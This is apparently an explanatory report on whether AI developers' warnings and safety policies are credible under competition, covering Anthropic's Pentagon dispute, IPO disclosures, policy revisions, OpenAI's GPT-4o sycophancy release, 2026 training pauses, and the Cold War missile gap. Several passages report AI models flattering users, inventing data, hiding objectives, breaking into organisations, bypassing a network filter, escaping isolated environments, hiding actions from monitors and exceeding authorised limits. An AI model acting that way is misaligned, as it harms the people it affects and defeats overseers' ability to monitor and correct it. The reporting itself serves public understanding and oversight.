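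The courts applied different statutes. The one before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it. The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

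Lin's ruling also remains in force, so the wider federal ban does not apply, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

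The two courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech, which is the question that matters for candour. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term can be principled, even noble, but is not itself speech. If the Pentagon would have treated a silent refusal the same way, Anthropic suffered for its caution rather than for what it said. The government says it would have, but Lin found that it had not proved this. A rival that had quietly refused the same terms would be a useful comparison, but Hegseth said no other vendor had raised the issue.

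Even in the government's version, a company that doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons but kept quiet and signed would have kept its contract, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants honest suppliers.

### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Whether or not the controls count as a punishment, they had a similar effect on investors, who learned that the government "can shut it down" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

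The reported cause of the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models was a bypass of their safeguards. A bypass would give officials the same reason to restrict any developer's powerful model, whether the developer had campaigned for regulation or never mentioned risk. The department lifted the controls in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which would be odd if it had wanted lasting revenge for the company's opinions.

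Calling the episode punishment for candour would require evidence that the government was responding to something Anthropic had disclosed or argued, or that it had been more lenient with a quieter company whose safeguards had failed in the same way. Hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute may have made officials harsher, but the controls alone do not show this. They do show that a safety failure can hurt a developer once officials know about it, which gives every developer reason both to find such flaws early and to keep quiet about them.

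### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026 and planned to list in mid-November. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic's IPO filing says its positions on AI safety could lead to its being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes another passage about "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company lists investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors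 face, and worse treatment in public contracts and staff visas as possible consequences, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). It does not name the president. It says it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says the Pentagon dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases.

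These passages are only weak evidence that candour is costly, because they are forecasts. American law lets investors sue over important omissions from a prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to list whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's statement that it will carry on anyway is more informative, because the law did not require that statement.

The filing is just as frank about the technology, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and they have become better at concealing their objectives. Nolan notes that the company admits its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". AI might also progress too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard new models, and the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

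Anthropic's promises are more modest. It says it will keep testing models before release but cannot guarantee that its safeguards will work. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the company but critical of its prospectus, finds that Anthropic will bring outside evaluators into the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company says it would otherwise lose to its rivals. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says the company wants investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

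Anthropic has also signed cloud computing contracts worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. That is nearly 13 times its revenue in the year to September 2026. Anthropic can still delay a model, but a long pause would ruin it unless its older models kept earning enough to pay for the contracts.

The warnings may still be sincere. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can believe that everyone would be better off without the race and still try to win it. An investor who reads the whole prospectus learns that Anthropic considers the danger real and does not intend to slow down alone.

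### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound powerful. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run largely automated attacks on about 30 organisations. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told a senator alarmed by the report that he was "being played by people who want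 regulatory capture" and that their real target was open-source AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, objects instead that developers overstate what their systems can do. If he is right, a company that warns about its nearly superhuman machine is also advertising one that does not exist. Marcus supports regulation, so a wish to avoid it does not explain his scepticism. He also doubts Anthropic's financial projections, and thezvi quotes him saying there is no "chance in hell" that the company will meet them.

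Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian law Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller developers from its main duties. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it does less to rule out an advantage over mid-sized rivals, which even a justified rule could give the largest company. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2% of revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold and about 0.03% for Anthropic.

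LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released open models that strict rules might have limited. And Anthropic's report on the hackers was less flattering to its product than an advertisement would be, since Anthropic admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. The general danger became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. But one real attack does not prove every earlier warning right, least of all the warnings about human extinction.

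Anthropic's prospectus counts somewhat against the theory that the company uses fear to impress investors. If the theory were right, one might expect the most vivid warnings in the document written to sell shares. According to thezvi, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as routine. He thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers may have chosen the dull wording, so this evidence is far from decisive.

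Neither self-interest nor sincerity determines whether a company's warning is accurate. Knowing the motive helps mainly when outsiders cannot check the claim itself, which is often the case with unreleased models.

### Which acts are costly signals

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (and the one that led to Toner's dispute with Altman), asks how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It applies the idea of costly signals, which comes from the study of international relations, and describes four ways of incurring the costs:

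- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or costly to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the signaller pays at the start and cannot recover.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, as with a promise to submit to regular inspections.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the signaller can earn them back by later conduct, for example if a model designed to be easier to understand turns out to sell better.

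Cost alone is not enough. Suppose that B is what a company gains if others believe it is careful. An act separates sincere companies from pretenders only if

cost to a sincere company < B < cost to a pretender

For example, a company that needs the time for safety tests anyway might lose 6 from a three-month delay, while one that only wants to launch might lose 14. If a careful reputation is worth 10, only the first company delays. If it is worth 20, both delay, and observers can't use the delay to tell them apart. So the more customers and governments reward the appearance of care, the more a company has to sacrifice before its actions deserve their trust.

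By this test, a public warning is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and can attract attention and customers. It constrains the company somewhat, since critics can point out when its conduct does not match. But a company can revise what it has said, as Anthropic did when it loosened its safety policy in February 2026. A warning may also hurt the company in ways it did not foresee. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank has urged the appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. A developer that saw this might decide to say less.

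A delayed release is better evidence, because the company gives up sales that it may never recover. *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, describes Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model as a costly signal. Anthropic had a version in 2022 but held it back until 2023, after ChatGPT was on the market, and said it had not wanted to speed up the race. But outsiders rarely know what a delay cost the company. A model may be late because it is unreliable, because the company lacks computing power, or because scarcity makes it more desirable, and in any of these cases the company can falsely claim that it delayed the release for safety.

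Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the strongest signal of the three because the company risked more than the contract. The contract was worth up to $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. After Hegseth's threat two days earlier, Amodei knew that the government might also cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors, and he refused anyway. A company that cared about the restrictions only for publicity would probably have looked for a compromise.

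Even so, a costly signal is evidence only about the issue over which the company accepted a loss. The refusal suggests that Anthropic was sincere about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is little evidence of whether the company would hold back a profitable model while rivals caught up, and no evidence of whether the two restrictions were wise.

### What warnings may have earned

Anthropic's revenue grew rather than collapsing as feared. It was over $16 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times the total for 2025, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. thezvi puts growth in that quarter at 45%, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, more than double that of the first. The second quarter was the first full one after Trump and Hegseth acted. The company reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the half-year, but $72 billion of this was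 an accounting charge for convertible notes and similar instruments, which became more valuable as the company did.

A majority of the appeals judges doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. But a company can lose customers and still grow if it gains others faster. To judge the harm, one would have to compare the valuation with what it would have been without the designation, which nobody knows.

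Some people did reward the refusal. The following weekend, Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. The timing makes the dispute a likely cause, although news coverage alone might bring curious users, and people who download a free app may not become paying customers. Thirty-eight people who work in AI, including employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

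The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The figures do not show why they moved. Many may have preferred Anthropic's attitude to risk, but they may also have wanted shares in a smaller company whose value was rising quickly, or a chance to work on a model that programmers liked.

Commercial factors explain the growth at least as well as trust does. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. thezvi blames the slower growth of the third quarter on users' dislike of several Anthropic models, data retention rules that put some customers off another, and how impressive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was. Anthropic was no less outspoken that summer. If he is right, customers respond strongly to quality, and a reputation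 for candour does not make up for a weaker model.

No published study appears to separate the effect of Anthropic's warnings from that of its products. An experiment could do this by showing corporate buyers descriptions of imaginary AI suppliers and asking which they would choose. The descriptions would randomly vary the price, the test scores and whether the supplier admits a serious limitation, and could also vary whether it has refused a government contract. The choices would show how much more or less buyers say they would pay a supplier that admits the limitation. A cheaper method would be to use records that Anthropic and its competitors already have to track sign-ups and cancellations around warnings that a company published on days when neither it nor a rival released a model.

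## Developers' safety policies and release decisions under competition

Competition could worsen release decisions in three ways, even at a company that warns the public about its models. The company may leave too little time for tests, accept more risk because it thinks a rival is ahead or careless, or fail to pass unfavourable findings to the people who decide. Companies' published policies are the best evidence of how much risk they will accept. Hurried tests and ignored findings mostly come to light through leaks and failures.

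### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Some testers of o3, which was then close to release, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure from Google, Meta, xAI and others. *The Washington Post* had already reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

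METR, which tested o3 before its release, gave some independent support to this account. It wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with only simple harnesses.

OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that shortly after the reports, the company published a new safety framework that combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automation could explain shorter tests even without competitive pressure, but outsiders have no data showing whether a few days of automated tests find the same problems that months of human work used to find.

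The evidence that competition shortened the tests is fairly good, although the sources are anonymous. But there is little evidence that it led to a worse decision, because the reports identified no danger in o3 that the short tests missed and longer ones would probably have caught.

### What a rival's release allows OpenAI to do

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision.

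One section covers the possibility that another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if:

- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
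- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists conditions for such an adjustment immediately after that statement, so the clause is less permissive than it sounds on its own.

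The first condition may still allow a lot of risk to build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 10% chance of defeating any one model's safeguards and need to succeed only once. If the models' weaknesses are unrelated, the risk is 19% with two models, 27% with three and 41% with five. Each release adds less risk than the one before, so every developer can say that its own contribution is small. If all the models share the same weakness, later releases add no risk, and the argument for relaxing safeguards is much stronger.

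The third condition sets a minimum, but it could be very low if a rival is careless enough. The duty to announce a change is probably the most useful of the three, because it would let others object. However, the safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not promise to announce how much that baseline affected a decision. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

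OpenAI said in 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's 2025 text said that OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it said that a revision of the framework was still to come.

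The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect how much risk it would accept, but it does not show that competition has had that effect. When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, it announced stronger safeguards and did not blame a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions it had undertaken not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain what the company gave up:

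- the promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place;
- the requirement to specify safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models;
- a commitment to security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models, which became a recommendation for the whole industry; and
- a commitment to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

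Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those meant to stop people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It also promised regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals, which it called public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest security standard it defined was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

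The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose influence. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

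Anthropic's earlier promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 reversed the default. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

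The duty to delay applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, much as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model drops precautions when the race is close. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them.

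Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the old promise. The April revision made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances. Later revisions changed two of the danger thresholds and the rules on who reviews or reads the risk reports.

Competition probably made a difference here, and not only because Anthropic said so. An impossible security standard would also be a problem for a developer with no rivals, but that developer could wait until the standard became possible to meet. Rivals make waiting much harder. However, investors who want quick returns would also make it harder, and some critics pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from its stock market listing.

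### When bad news would stop the company

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, gives a different main reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year, chiefly to correct flaws in the design. One flaw concerned how bad news travels inside a company.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. The policy was intended to enforce caution, but it also gave the company a reason to overclaim about safety, especially because its competitors would have kept going.

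Nokia's staff hid problems because they feared their bosses. At Anthropic, the people assessing a model may have had to worry about how their answer would affect the whole company, even if no manager threatened them. Karnofsky was describing his own employer's weaknesses, which makes him more credible on this point, but he was also defending a change he had promoted.

He expects the new policy to make honesty easier, because a finding of high risk no longer automatically triggers a pause. But this change also reduces Anthropic's duty of caution, so such a finding may have less effect on its decisions. The company can now report that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, provided that it explains why.

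Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would keep it, and prefer openness about this to a promise that the company would break. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. To that extent, the company had let people believe an overclaim about its caution, and it lost some trust when it corrected this.

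### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's clearest bad release decision was to launch an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

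Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Signal | Result | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Counted in favour of release |
| A trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version | Counted heavily in favour |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly "off" | Overruled |
| A specific test for flattery | Did not exist | Could not count against release |

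OpenAI concluded that it had made the wrong decision, and thought the training was partly at fault. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery. In El and Zou's experiment, models learned in much the same way to write whatever an audience preferred.

The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good.

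The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to a number than to the testers' impressions. Lack of time may have contributed, because a longer trial might have shown whether people still liked the flattery after a month, but OpenAI did not blame a rushed schedule.

OpenAI did not blame competitors in its review either. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the flattering version had won the trial partly because people who used it were more likely to come back each day. A company with no rivals would also want its customers to return. Competition makes each returning customer more valuable, because those who leave may go to Google or Anthropic, but nothing published shows that this changed the decision. There is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI gave commercial measures more weight than a warning, but only weak evidence that it did so because of competition.

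### Pauses and a cancelled release

Competition does not seem to always prevent caution. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models and cancelled a release, and Anthropic suspended some of its work.

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning for models it plans to release | The Hugging Face breach in July | Two weeks | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
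| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The breach and Astra's skill at hacking | Until 28 August | The run went ahead under stricter rules |
| Anthropic stops external cyber tests and pauses riskier training | Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI stops training and internal use of its best models | A model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
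| OpenAI cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Reported on 28 September | Google announced a new flagship model two days later |

The first pause affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from the new precautions. Monitoring alone increased the computing used by the monitored activity by roughly 20%. The company had strong reasons to protect itself as well as the public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems.

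The August pause did not obviously help OpenAI's rivals. JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* dates the restart of a large training run to 28 August, the day OpenAI says it began training the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof a week later. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the same score on its index.

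Astra's release does not show that competition made OpenAI reckless. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity only two days before releasing it, but it had been preparing for that result since 7 August. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company restricted the most dangerous functions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that, three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

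Anthropic announced its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Claude had been running without the monitoring used on public versions when it broke into the three organisations. Anthropic released a new model the day after announcing the measures, so the pause did not visibly affect its launches, though it may have delayed later ones. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth break-in. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses probably overlapped, in which case neither company fell as far behind its main rival as it would have by pausing alone. The companies do not appear to have planned the overlap.

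OpenAI's second pause is more informative about warnings that don't lead to action. An internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it bypassed a network filter to consult an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an expected automatic shutdown failed, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

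A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity with a likely serious security violation unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alarm fell into that category, the company missed its own standard by about two hours. The known causes are a technical failure and unclear procedures. There is no evidence that pressure to keep the run going also slowed people down, though it could have.

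OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents attack its defences, with hints from researchers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults the agents found before it resumed training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer under less pressure might have waited for outside confirmation, or it might just as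 easily have trusted its own engineers.

Rivals had more to gain from the cancelled release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Artificial Analysis scored it at 58, five points above Astra's score earlier that month. OpenAI's 11-day pause began only two days before the launch, so it cannot explain that lead. But by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a chance to narrow the gap. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to the internal safety tests. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, since business customers would dislike a model that exceeds its instructions.

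These decisions count against the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents any developer from stopping. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect a safety policy to cause a significant unilateral slowdown at any frontier company. OpenAI's two training pauses only partly contradict him, because they lasted about 25 days in total and mainly followed earlier security failures at the company. OpenAI's framework did contribute in August, when some work on Astra stayed on hold until it met the stricter rules for a model that might be Critical. A harder test would be a long pause over a danger that has not yet caused an incident, while a rival with a comparable model carries on.

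## The record of rivalry between states

States, like companies, have reasons to misstate what they can do. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two states fight when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on terms in advance. One of his answers is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and may gain by misstating them.

Suppose that states A and B dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A c₁ and B c₂. A prefers peace if its share of the territory is at least p − c₁, and B prefers peace if A's share is at most p + c₂. Because war is costly to both, there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. If p is 0.6 and each cost is 0.1, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

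Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.85. A wants at least 0.75, but B, unaware of the weapon, will concede only 0.7. A could tell B about the weapon, but if B believed such claims, it would concede up to 0.95, so a state without the weapon would make the same claim. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* concludes that talk conveys nothing meaningful because weak states always have this reason to bluff.

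A state gains by overstating its strength if its rival would back down and cannot soon check the claim. It gains by hiding its strength if the rival would respond by building more weapons, developing a defence or attacking early. Leaders often have to guess how a rival will respond, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev probably guessed wrong in the late 1950s.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter released in 2011, describes the four years in which American officials argued about how many such missiles the Soviets would have.

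Khrushchev encouraged the highest guesses about Soviet missile numbers. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper from June of that year treated this as fact. Soviet secrecy made the boast more believable by hiding the evidence against it.

In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected another 20 to 30 Soviet test flights by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The intelligence agencies accepted this, but their next estimate, approved in February 1960, was still far too high.

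| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Actual number | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate of deployed Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the analysts had assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile could not stay fueled for long and needed enormous support facilities, so the Soviets built few and waited for a better model.

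CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" compared the number of missiles the United States planned to build with a mistaken forecast of how many the Soviets would build.

### Who gained, and what happened to doubters

By August 1960 the American agencies could not agree on how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Air Force predicted 700, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes, which they say supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, could expect more money if the threat was large. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, the worst offender in using the scare to increase the Pentagon's budget. Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, supported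 the Air Force's criticism of President Eisenhower, and Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Competition for funds within the American military produced both the worst estimate, from the Air Force, and the best, from the Army and Navy, which had a reason to doubt their rival's figures. Self-interest is only part of the explanation. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and no stake in the Pentagon's budget, and they judged Soviet ICBMs more accurately but did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

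Doubters had a hard time, though they did not suffer as critics of the Great Leap Forward did. On 29 January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told two Senate committees that the Soviets probably had about ten operational ICBMs and were not running a crash programme. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the government had changed its "yardstick" from what the Soviets could build to what they probably intended to build. The committees' lawyer then cross-examined Dulles until the hearing closed. Dulles was angry, but he responded usefully by creating a task force of about 30 analysts to search for any missiles that had been missed.

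The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites but was slow to share it, and the chairman of the committee reviewing the evidence, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it. By April 1960 his analysts had examined about 95 places and confirmed only one, the known test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and nobody could disprove this until spy planes had covered the whole country.

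Weapons and Warfare claims that Eisenhower knew from secret U-2 spy plane photographs that Khrushchev was lying. Parkinson and Potter's account suggests that he had good reason to doubt Khrushchev but no proof. Eisenhower would not publish the photographs, so the public had only his word, which many did not accept.

### What the satellites found, and what had been built

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights. That August an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite pictures himself and said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. That spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of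 a huge programme that barely existed.

Even then, the estimates fell slowly. In June 1961 the joint estimate was still 50 to 100 missiles, and the Air Force estimated "at least 120". In September, after better photographs, the agencies reduced the joint estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which ended the dispute.

By then the United States had responded to the missiles it feared. Eisenhower had sped up work on submarines that carried Polaris missiles and agreed to place medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In March 1961, a month after McNamara's statement, Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minutemen. Most of them came after the gap had disappeared, so the false estimates cannot explain the whole build-up. But in a speech that year, McNamara said the United States would not have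 needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

Khrushchev's boasts did not win him much. He gave the West a six-month deadline over Berlin, but dropped it when NATO's members stood together. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

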